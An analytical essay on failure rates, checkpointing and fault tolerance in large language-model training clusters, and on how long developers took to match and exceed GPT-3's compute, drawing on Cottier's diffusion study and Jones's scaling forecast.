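OPT-175B had about 105 hardware restarts in two months on 992 GPUs. Counting two months as 60 days gives

992 × 24 × 60 ÷ 105 ≈ 13,600 GPU-hours per interruption

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 466 interruptions over 54 days for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, 419 of them unexpected. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, so

16,384 × 24 × 54 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

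The two counts measure slightly different things. OPT's count covers only hardware failures and is partly an estimate. Llama 3's covers all unexpected stops, about 78 percent of which were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. It leaves out planned maintenance, which stopped the run at least once a day. Meta also used different chips, training OPT on A100s rented from a cloud company and Llama 3 on its own H100s.

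Failure rates vary between training runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* gives a count for one bad fortnight of OPT's training that implies a higher rate than the run as a whole, and also has figures for BLOOM and for Acme, a research cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, or about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure, which is close to the rate in OPT's bad fortnight. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers available. Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers.

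| Run or cluster | GPUs | What the count covers | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, one fortnight | 992 | Interruptions of all kinds | 8,300 or fewer |
| OPT-175B, whole run | 992 | Hardware restarts | 13,600 |
| Acme | over 1,000 | Failures, one every 1–2 days | 24,000–48,000 |
| BLOOM | 384 | GPU failures only | 32,000–65,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Unexpected interruptions | 50,700 |
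| LLM360 K2 | 480 | Hardware issues | about 81,000 |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | Interruptions | 83,500 |

OPT's rate is the worst in the table, and BLOOM's rate suggests that an A100 cluster of the same period could do better. The rate for Meta's later job assumes eight GPUs per server. Nothing in the table suggests that chips in large clusters fail more often than chips in small ones, so it seems fair to divide each rate by the number of chips:

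| Chips | Time between stops at OPT's rate | Time between stops at Llama 3's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27 hours | 4.2 days |
| 27,500 | 30 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 500,000 | 98 seconds | 6 minutes |

The first and last rows are Jones's two clusters. An engineer could look after 500 chips by hand, but with 500,000, the next failure would usually come before anybody had found the cause of the last one.

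### Saving and restarting

Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while rare ones lose more work at each failure. If training pauses for a time δ to save, a failure comes every M minutes on average, and the software saves every τ minutes, the share of time lost is about

δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The second term follows because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The sum is smallest at

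τ = √(2δM)

where the two terms are equal and the total loss is √(2δ/M). Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. Each restart also costs a time R, which adds R/M to the loss. For 27,500 chips, with one minute to save and ten minutes to restart, the sums come out as follows:

| | Stop every 30 minutes (OPT's rate) | Stop every 1.8 hours (Llama 3's rate) |
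|---|---|---|
| Best time between checkpoints | 7.7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Lost to saving and repeated work | 26% | 13% |
| Lost to restarting | 34% | 9% |
| Useful training | 40% | 78% |

Under the same assumptions, OPT-175B would have lost only about 6 percent of its time on 992 GPUs. It actually lost between a third and nearly half, so a typical stop must have wasted much more than ten minutes. If failures accounted for all the lost time, each stop would have wasted four hours or more. Diverging losses caused some of the delay, but even at one hour per stop, a 27,500-chip cluster with OPT's failure rate would have made no progress.

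At Llama 3's failure rate, a developer can make up for lost time by adding chips. About 38,500 chips do as much work as 27,500 that never fail, at 40 percent more cost. At OPT's rate, adding chips is not enough, because more chips also mean more stops. By this formula, useful work peaks at about 25,000 chips, which do only as much as 11,000 that never fail, so the hundredfold run would take more than seven months instead of three. The formula is crude when losses are this large, because it assumes chips can fail even during a restart. If they fail only while training, the maximum rises to the work of about 23,000 chips that never fail, which is still short of the 27,500 needed.

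Faster recovery removes this limit. If saving a checkpoint takes five seconds and restarting takes three minutes, about 35,000 chips are enough for a hundredfold run, even at OPT's failure rate. Such a run on A100s therefore needed either chips that failed less often than the ones Meta rented or software that recovered in minutes without a person's help.

### From ten thousand chips to a hundred thousand

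Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU chips, split evenly between two pods. Only the gradients exchanged between copies of the model crossed between the pods. Google reported that the two pods together ran about 1.95 times as fast as one, so the slower link between them slowed training very little.

ByteDance made recovery largely automatic in MegaScale. Each server sends a regular signal to a controlling program. If the signal stops, the program halts the job, tests every server, replaces the faulty ones and restarts from the latest checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint pauses training for only a few seconds, because the GPUs copy their state to the server's main memory and a background process writes it to disk. In a production run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, the job restarted over 100 times. The software handled more than 90 percent of the faults automatically, took less than ten minutes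 on average to find and test for a fault, and caught up on the lost work within 15 minutes. Jiang and colleagues report that the job spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training. Llama 3's training reached a similar share, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

Finding the fault was often the hard part. When one GPU hangs, thousands of others wait for it and then report timeouts. ByteDance's engineers had every GPU record what it was doing when it timed out, then looked for the GPUs that had recorded nothing, since those had hung. Kokolis and colleagues had a related problem with faulty servers, which can go back into service and stop one job after another. They run health checks on every server every five minutes and aim never to lose a second job to the same machine.

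At about 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job after each failure became impractical. Meta's engineers put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart time at ten, even after much effort to shorten it, which left 44 percent of the time for training. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. That figure implies one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At the smaller job's rate, the larger cluster would have stopped about every 50 minutes. The larger cluster may have been newer and less settled, or some kinds of fault may grow faster than the number of chips.

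Meta's solution, tested on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, was to train 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs. When a chip fails, only its own copy stops, and the other 11 go on training with a slightly smaller batch. Once repaired, the copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one while the others complete a training step. It has computed nothing in that step, so it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the same update as the others. From the next step it trains normally.

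The engineers estimate that this raises useful training to 80 percent. Of every 18 minutes, the cluster runs at full speed for eight, at eleven twelfths of full speed for seven while the failed copy recovers, and not at all for three:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The paper misprints 11/12 as 11/18, but its result of 80 percent matches the correct fraction. The engineers measured the three-minute stall in one short test, in which they deliberately killed one copy, and they expect to halve it by fixing two faults they found. They checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and saw no lasting difference.

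OpenAI ran into similar limits with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes OpenAI staff discussing the training. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said they could not have trained the model on the software they had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute, so they had to train across several. For the next tenfold increase, he most wanted fault tolerance designed together with the training job, and he described the existing system as at the edge of what they could keep running. According to the quotations, fixing a few faults early in the run made it much faster, and the estimated finishing time fell from about two years to something realistic. The page relies on a machine transcript with visible errors, but Tootoonchian's main points are clear.

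Work on this barrier continues. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, two OpenAI engineers discuss a new network that is said to have removed "one of the key barriers to continuing to scale". OpenAI is judging its own product here, but the claim suggests that it had regarded networking as a real limit.

### New problems, or the old ones more often

Most failures in large runs, such as broken memory, processors, cables and disks, also happen in a cluster of 500 chips, only less often. Jiang and colleagues found, for example, that about 0.5 percent of their servers were clearly slower than the rest, some taking about 10 percent longer over the same calculation, and the whole job ran at the pace of the slowest. At that rate, a job on 128 servers, about the size of OPT-175B's, has a 47 percent chance of including at least one slow server. With 1,536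 servers (12,288 GPUs), it is practically certain.

Some faults look new only because they are too rare to appear in a small run. The clearest case is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects reports of six interruptions from this cause in Llama 3's 54 days of training and of one event every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini. The Llama 3 figure is one event per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, OPT-175B would probably have had none, and a hundredfold run on 27,500 chips over 90 days would have had about 17. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Software that only restarts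 a run after a crash can't protect against this kind of corruption, because the run doesn't crash.

Other problems come from scale itself. Setting up the communication groups for Megatron-LM took Jiang and colleagues 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, partly because the time for one component grew with the square of the number of chips. If all of the set-up time had grown that way, it would have exceeded ten hours on 12,288 GPUs. Rewriting the code cut it to under 30 seconds. Meta had a similar problem at a larger scale, where opening the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 with 98,000. Scale also causes power swings, because a building's electricity use drops sharply when tens of thousands of GPUs stop to wait for one another, then jumps when they resume. Meta added a mechanism to smooth these swings, but it caused 45 seconds of the three-minute stall.

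Each tenfold increase in chips therefore brought mostly the same faults, but so often that the old remedies no longer worked. A run on about 1,000 chips could rely on engineers on call, one on 10,000 needed automatic restarts, and one on 100,000 had to be able to continue without some of its chips. Jones guessed correctly that such remedies would be possible but slow to validate. Some of them can be tested cheaply. Meta's engineers simulated 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors and found that the program that decides which copies are healthy took nine seconds, which they cut to 0.7 before the real cluster was ready. Such a test does not reveal faults in the GPUs themselves.

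Jones's figure of 500,000 chips exceeds anything publicly documented. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs and concluded that restarts can take up most of the running time above 100,000 GPUs. In their method, several groups of chips hold the same data, so another group can take over when a server fails. They estimate that this cuts training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication, but it still requires two to three times the computation. At that scale, a developer would have to devote a large share of its chips to reliability.

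## How long the scale-up took, and how much of the delay was engineering

No publicly known training run used 100 times GPT-3's compute within 18 months of Jones's post. OpenAI came nearest with GPT-4, which used roughly 64 times as much and finished training about 27 months after the GPT-3 paper. Engineering accounts for a large part of that wait, but for much less of the time other companies took to match GPT-3, which depended more on when they started.

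### The runs after GPT-3

The table compares six runs by compute rather than model size, because DeepMind found in 2022 that smaller models trained on more text do as well as larger ones. The figures in the last column, except GPT-4's, use OpenAI's formula of six operations per parameter per training token. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated the end dates for Megatron-Turing and PaLM.

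| Model and developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training ended | Months after GPT-3 | Published | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | December 2020 | 7 | December 2021 | 1.6 |
| Megatron-Turing, Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | about July 2021 | 14 | October 2021 | 2.7 |
| PaLM, Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | about November 2021 | 18 | April 2022 | 8 |
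| OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | 300 billion | January 2022 | 19 | May 2022 | 1.0 |
| BLOOM, BigScience | 176 billion | 350 billion | July 2022 | 25 | July 2022 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | undisclosed | undisclosed | August 2022 | 27 | March 2023 | about 64 |

The figures for GPT-4 are the least certain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of its researchers told Cottier that its compute estimates are generally good to within a factor of two, which would put GPT-4's training compute at about 30 to 130 times GPT-3's. The date training ended is also slightly ambiguous. Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), a LessWrong summary written the day after the release, gives August 2022 but notes that OpenAI kept improving the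 model afterwards and did not explain what "finished training" meant.

Jones's forecast of a hundredfold jump within "months" had a deadline of either January 2022 or October 2022, depending on where the count starts. By January 2022 the largest finished run was PaLM, at 8 times GPT-3's compute, so the forecast was off by a factor of 12. By October 2022 GPT-4's training had finished, and the forecast was off by a factor of less than two, although nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have known. Jones had expected the big projects to come from Google and Facebook. In this period Google reached 8 times GPT-3's compute, and Facebook's owner, Meta, only matched GPT-3's compute with a dense model.

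The dates also weaken Gwern's evidence that DeepMind lacked conviction. When Gwern remarked in October 2020 that nobody had published a rival to GPT-3, DeepMind was two months from finishing one, Gopher. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that work on scaling up language models began soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind then didn't announce Gopher for a year, so outsiders couldn't tell its silence from a lack of interest.

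### Jones's retrospective

Looking back in the spring of 2021, Jones called his own post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He thought he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the money. He had assumed that his reaction to GPT-3 was near the median, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

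He thought there was a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times GPT-3's size within 18 months. PaLM came out a year later with 8 times GPT-3's compute, so the revised forecast was about right.

His funding explanation is less certain. He inferred it from the absence of announcements, and by then DeepMind had already paid for Gopher and OpenAI had started, or was about to start, the work that led to GPT-4. The explanation fits Google better. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models there, told Cottier that Google "clearly had the resources" to build a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that she was not sure it would have been a priority.

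About ten months after Jones's retrospective, another commenter reported that people who trained large models were confident of seeing 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade, but not within two years. The commenter did not say whether these people had money or engineering in mind.

### Cottier's study of GPT-3's imitators

Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most careful attempt to explain the delay. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly on case studies of nine models, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters on every word, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. By September 2022 he had found 13 such models. Cottier warns in the introduction to the project's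 database that the data are incomplete and do not always come from the most reliable source.

He measured two lags from the publication of the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind's Gopher came after seven months, and he was 90 percent confident that it was the first model to beat GPT-3. OPT-175B, the first successful model explicitly intended to replicate GPT-3, came after 23 months. He later accepted that OPT-175B was probably not as good as GPT-3, so the lag to a publicly available equal was probably longer.

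Cottier also estimated what a team would have needed in order to match GPT-3 by May 2022. His model of the cost is

cost = C·Q·K·D ÷ U

where Q is the compute of the final run and C is the price per operation of a rented A100 working at its rated peak. U is the share of that peak the team reaches. K is the ratio of all the compute spent, including tests and failed runs, to the compute of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team really pays, which is lowest for companies that own their chips. At the cloud price of $2.93 an hour, C times Q comes to $0.82 million for GPT-3's compute. His three examples then work out as follows:

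| Team | U | K | D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers, each with a year or more at this work | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

From such cases Cottier concluded that a total budget of about $2 million (90 percent range $0.5 million to $5 million) would have been enough only for the best laboratories, which he took to be Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and possibly a few others. About $10 million ($3 million to $30 million) would have been enough for four people with a combined two years of experience with billion-parameter models. He was 70 percent confident that these conclusions were broadly right, to within a factor of two.

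The less expert team pays almost nine times as much as the leading laboratory. Slower use of the chips contributes a factor of 1.7, extra tests and failed runs a factor of 2.5, and more expensive hardware a factor of 2.1. If these inputs are right, skill matters about twice as much as owning the chips. The value of K is mostly a guess. One industry researcher told Cottier that it wouldn't be shocking if a team learning from scratch spent ten times the cost of the final run. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, spent only half as much on preliminary work as on the final run of its 20-billion-parameter model, but Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, thought the team had probably been "a bit lucky".

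Cottier admits that the formula leaves out how long a project takes. The formula shows how money can make up for inexperience, which is relevant to the claims about affordability and breadth but not very relevant to the claim about months.

About 40 percent of the core team on these projects worked on infrastructure (training software, splitting the model across chips, scaling and efficiency), with a range of 15 to 60 percent. For GPT-3, 13 of the 31 authors had such roles.

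### Whether compute was the bottleneck

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to producing GPT-3-like models, and machine learning and engineering expertise as the second. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had produced such a model by itself. Every developer that succeeded either was a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, or worked with one.

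The cost ratio is weak evidence for the ranking. As Cottier says in a footnote, talent can be the tighter limit even when salaries are a small part of the bill, because it takes time to produce people with the right skills. He also guesses that thousands of companies and most governments could have afforded the compute. If so, lack of money did not stop most of them. Very few organisations had the money, the chips, the staff and the desire for such a training run all at once, and his data cannot show how much each of these mattered.

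Cottier's ranking also doesn't apply to the leaders. He thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the insight that scaling up language models would work so predictably. That supports Gwern's argument about conviction, though Irving's account suggests DeepMind partly had the insight before GPT-3. Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up other developers, followed by donated compute and then open-source training tools.

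Another objection is that GPT-3 may be an unusual case. One reader asked why small groups had caught up so much faster with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Cottier answered that Stable Diffusion, one of the systems that caught up, needed only about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and that its developers used A100s, which he rated as up to six times more efficient than V100s. Together these differences would make it about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. The faster spread of the cheaper model supports his view of compute. He also said that if his case studies did not generalise at all, his probabilities for the broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average.

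EleutherAI is the best test case because its founding goal was to replicate GPT-3, according to Sid Black, the main developer of its 20-billion-parameter model. It stopped at that size in January 2022, having used between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's compute, depending on which of Cottier's two figures is right. Google's free TPU programme had not provided enough compute for a model of GPT-3's size, and the cloud company CoreWeave then donated GPUs. Black told Cottier that the team lacked compute more than talent. From this, Cottier inferred with 65 percent confidence that the team could have matched GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough chips. Biderman also told him that the team was "quite compute-constrained" and had tested less than it probably should have.

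### Where Meta's 23 months went

Cottier puts the OPT project at 78 days from its start to a trained model, 33 of them the training time Meta had planned. Counting back from 6 January 2022, the project began around 20 October 2021. The 23 months therefore divide as follows:

| Stage | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper to start of the project | 16.7 months | 72% |
| Project, including false starts and the final run | 2.6 months | 11% |
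| Trained model to publication | 3.9 months | 17% |

On this division, starting late accounted for six times as much of the delay as doing the work. But the 16.7 months before the start may also include engineering delays, if Meta had to wait for software or chips, or needed practice first.

**Tools.** Meta's software sharded the weights, a feature Microsoft's team had not yet implemented in May 2020. The Nvidia team's guide to combining methods at this scale came out in April 2021. If Meta could not sensibly have started before then, missing tools explain up to 11 of the 17 months. Cottier estimates a much shorter delay from the lack of open-source code, at two weeks for OPT, with a range of one to six, and two months for EleutherAI's model. But he was estimating how much sooner projects would have finished with better public code, not whether Meta could have started a year earlier.

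DeepMind's experience suggests that a strong team did not need to wait for new methods. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, the model's parameters and optimizer state took up 2.5 tebibytes. Each core of Google's TPUv3 chips had 16 gibibytes of memory, so holding them required at least 160 cores. DeepMind combined tensor parallelism, sharding of the optimizer state, and recomputing activations, all of which were already public. It found that these methods added only about 10 percent overhead because the links between TPUs were fast, and it used pipelining only between pods of 1,024 chips. Meta had no TPUs, so DeepMind's experience does not settle whether Meta could have done the same.

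PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from Huawei and several partners, supports the same conclusion. Its developers trained the 207-billion-parameter network at about the same time as Gopher, by Cottier's estimate. They used only about 40 billion tokens and about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Splitting a model of that size across processors was evidently possible early on, and the developers stopped far short of a full-length run.

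Cottier thinks a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with billion-parameter models, which four people could gain in six months if they had the machines. EleutherAI's team trained several models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of 6 billion before attempting 20 billion, and Biderman told Cottier that by then they largely knew what they were doing. Meta had trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters. People can also take their experience to a new company. One commenter guessed that Anthropic, whose founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after the company began. If so, an experienced team could find chips, write software and train the model in that time.

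**Chips.** Several groups began almost as soon as they had machines. The GLM team received its computing sponsorship on 26 April 2022 and started training on 6 May, after months of failed trials. The South Korean internet company Naver acquired a supercomputer in October 2020 and announced a 204-billion-parameter model in May 2021. Meta needed only about a thousand A100s, a small order even in 2020, so scarcity probably didn't hold it back for long. Price may have mattered more, since a company in no hurry could save a lot by waiting. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a drop due mostly to better GPUs.

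GPT-3 was also early. Cottier estimates that it appeared 11 months before the trend in training compute would have predicted, with a range of 5 to 17 months. His estimate is a weighted average of three figures: 25 months from the average trend (30 percent), 2 months from an adjusted trend (50 percent), and 12 months from one researcher's remark (20 percent). The average is shaky because the figures differ so widely. But if GPT-3 was about a year ahead of the trend, the companies that followed in 2021 were roughly on schedule, and a "delay" of about a year needs no special explanation.

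Since these waits could overlap, their lengths can't simply be added together. At the low end, engineering accounts for the project itself and Cottier's two weeks, about 3 of the 23 months. At the high end, it also accounts for the whole wait until April 2021, for a total of about 14 months. Because DeepMind and PanGu-alpha's developers managed without the later tools, engineering's share is probably in the lower half of that range, and a third of the delay is a reasonable guess. The rest was spent deciding to build the model, waiting for a good price, and preparing the release.

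### Where OpenAI's time went

OpenAI had no reason to doubt that scaling worked, and its staff had already trained a model of GPT-3's size. Its next large step therefore tells more about engineering than Meta's replication does. In OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company's announcement of March 2023, it says that it had spent the past two years rebuilding all its deep learning software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. If that work began around March 2021, the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 divides very differently from Meta's:

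| | Before the project | Building and training | Trained model to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, equal to GPT-3's compute | 17 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| GPT-4, about 64 times GPT-3's compute | about 10 months | about 17 months | 7 months |

Building and training GPT-4 took about six times as long as building and training OPT-175B. The GPT-4 work took up about half of the whole period, or nearly two thirds of the 27 months up to the end of training.

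Part of the delay came from the need for a new machine. On the 10,000-GPU machine Microsoft had built for OpenAI by 2020, a run with 64 times GPT-3's compute would have taken about two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system about a year before announcing GPT-4, so GPT-4's own run probably lasted about five months. At the speed Meta got from its A100s, finishing the 64-fold run in five months with no lost time would take about 14,000 A100s, more than twice as many as Meta's research cluster had in January 2022.

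The test run supports the argument that laboratories learn by doing, since OpenAI says the run helped it find and fix bugs and that GPT-4's training was then "unprecedentedly stable". But OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. By Epoch's estimate, those models used less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Once the software behaved the same way at every scale, OpenAI could predict the largest model's loss without training models at each size in between.

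Some of the 17 months may have had nothing to do with engineering barriers. Three commenters on Robert_AIZI's summary, none of whom had inside information, offered explanations for the delay. Gwern wasn't surprised by a quiet 2020 and early 2021, because OpenAI was busy turning GPT-3 into a product and had no serious competitor. Gwern was more puzzled that training had apparently not started until about February 2022, and wondered whether a large research effort had failed in the meantime. Another commenter thought OpenAI needed the time to build systems for serving customers and a supercomputer for runs 100 times larger than GPT-3. A third suggested that the pandemic had slowed everything down.

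If OpenAI had started in June 2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in about November 2021, two months before the earlier of Jones's deadlines. That pace would have been hard to match, though, because the A100 was only just going on sale and OpenAI had not yet learned the lessons of operating GPT-3 commercially. By this calculation, engineering required at least about a year and a half, which only just counts as "months" in Jones's sense of the word.

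### Runs that left no record

Most of the public evidence about training trouble comes from latecomers. Meta, BigScience and the GLM team wrote openly about their failed starts, and all of them were training a dense model of this size for the first time. OpenAI published no comparable log, so the public record could make large runs look harder than they were for the leaders. However, OpenAI called GPT-4's training unprecedentedly stable, which implies that its earlier large runs were less stable.

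Failed attempts bias the evidence in the opposite direction. If another 13 projects had failed in private alongside the 13 models Cottier found, half of all attempts would have failed, but the published papers would look the same. Cottier did look for failures. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told him about two more projects inspired by GPT-3, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese one, but both were far too small to count as replications. Cottier could not rule out secret projects at intelligence agencies.

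Runs that nobody attempted are harder still to count. A company that decided in 2020 not to spend $100 million on a model may have doubted that scaling would work, doubted that its engineers could manage it, or been unable to get the chips. Companies rarely make such reasons public, and Cottier expected the three leading developers to publish less in future than they had in the previous three years. Companies also delay publishing their successes. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine. Papers alone therefore made progress look slower than it was.

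### The three overhang claims against the dates

Jones's claim that a large company could afford a hundredfold scale-up holds even with Cottier's higher figures. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, compared with Jones's $5 million, and that trial runs brought the total to $49 million. A hundredfold scale-up with the same proportion of trial runs would cost $4.9 billion, about an eighth of what one of Jones's large companies spent in a year on research and capital equipment. At the prices Meta paid a year and a half later, it would cost about $600 million. OpenAI and Microsoft then paid for a run most of the way to that size.

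The prediction of "months" was wrong for a hundredfold increase in compute. Eighteen months after GPT-3, the largest training run had used eight times its compute. Engineering alone can explain the shortfall, because even OpenAI, which had the money and believed in scaling, seems to have needed about 17 months of building and training for a 64-fold increase. A team as well prepared as DeepMind's could realistically have matched GPT-3 in months.

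The breadth claim was false in 2020 but later became partly true at GPT-3's scale, which about a dozen developers had matched by autumn 2022. One was AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised $34.5 million and used public code from Nvidia and Microsoft to train a 178-billion-parameter model by about June 2021. AI21 Labs was a small newcomer and succeeded within a year, which is evidence against the strongest form of the filter view, although it has not published a log showing how many attempts it took. Gwern never heard anyone call its model noticeably better than GPT-3. In August 2022, no developer other than OpenAI was known to have trained a model at GPT-4's scale. The next largest disclosed run was PaLM, which used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute.
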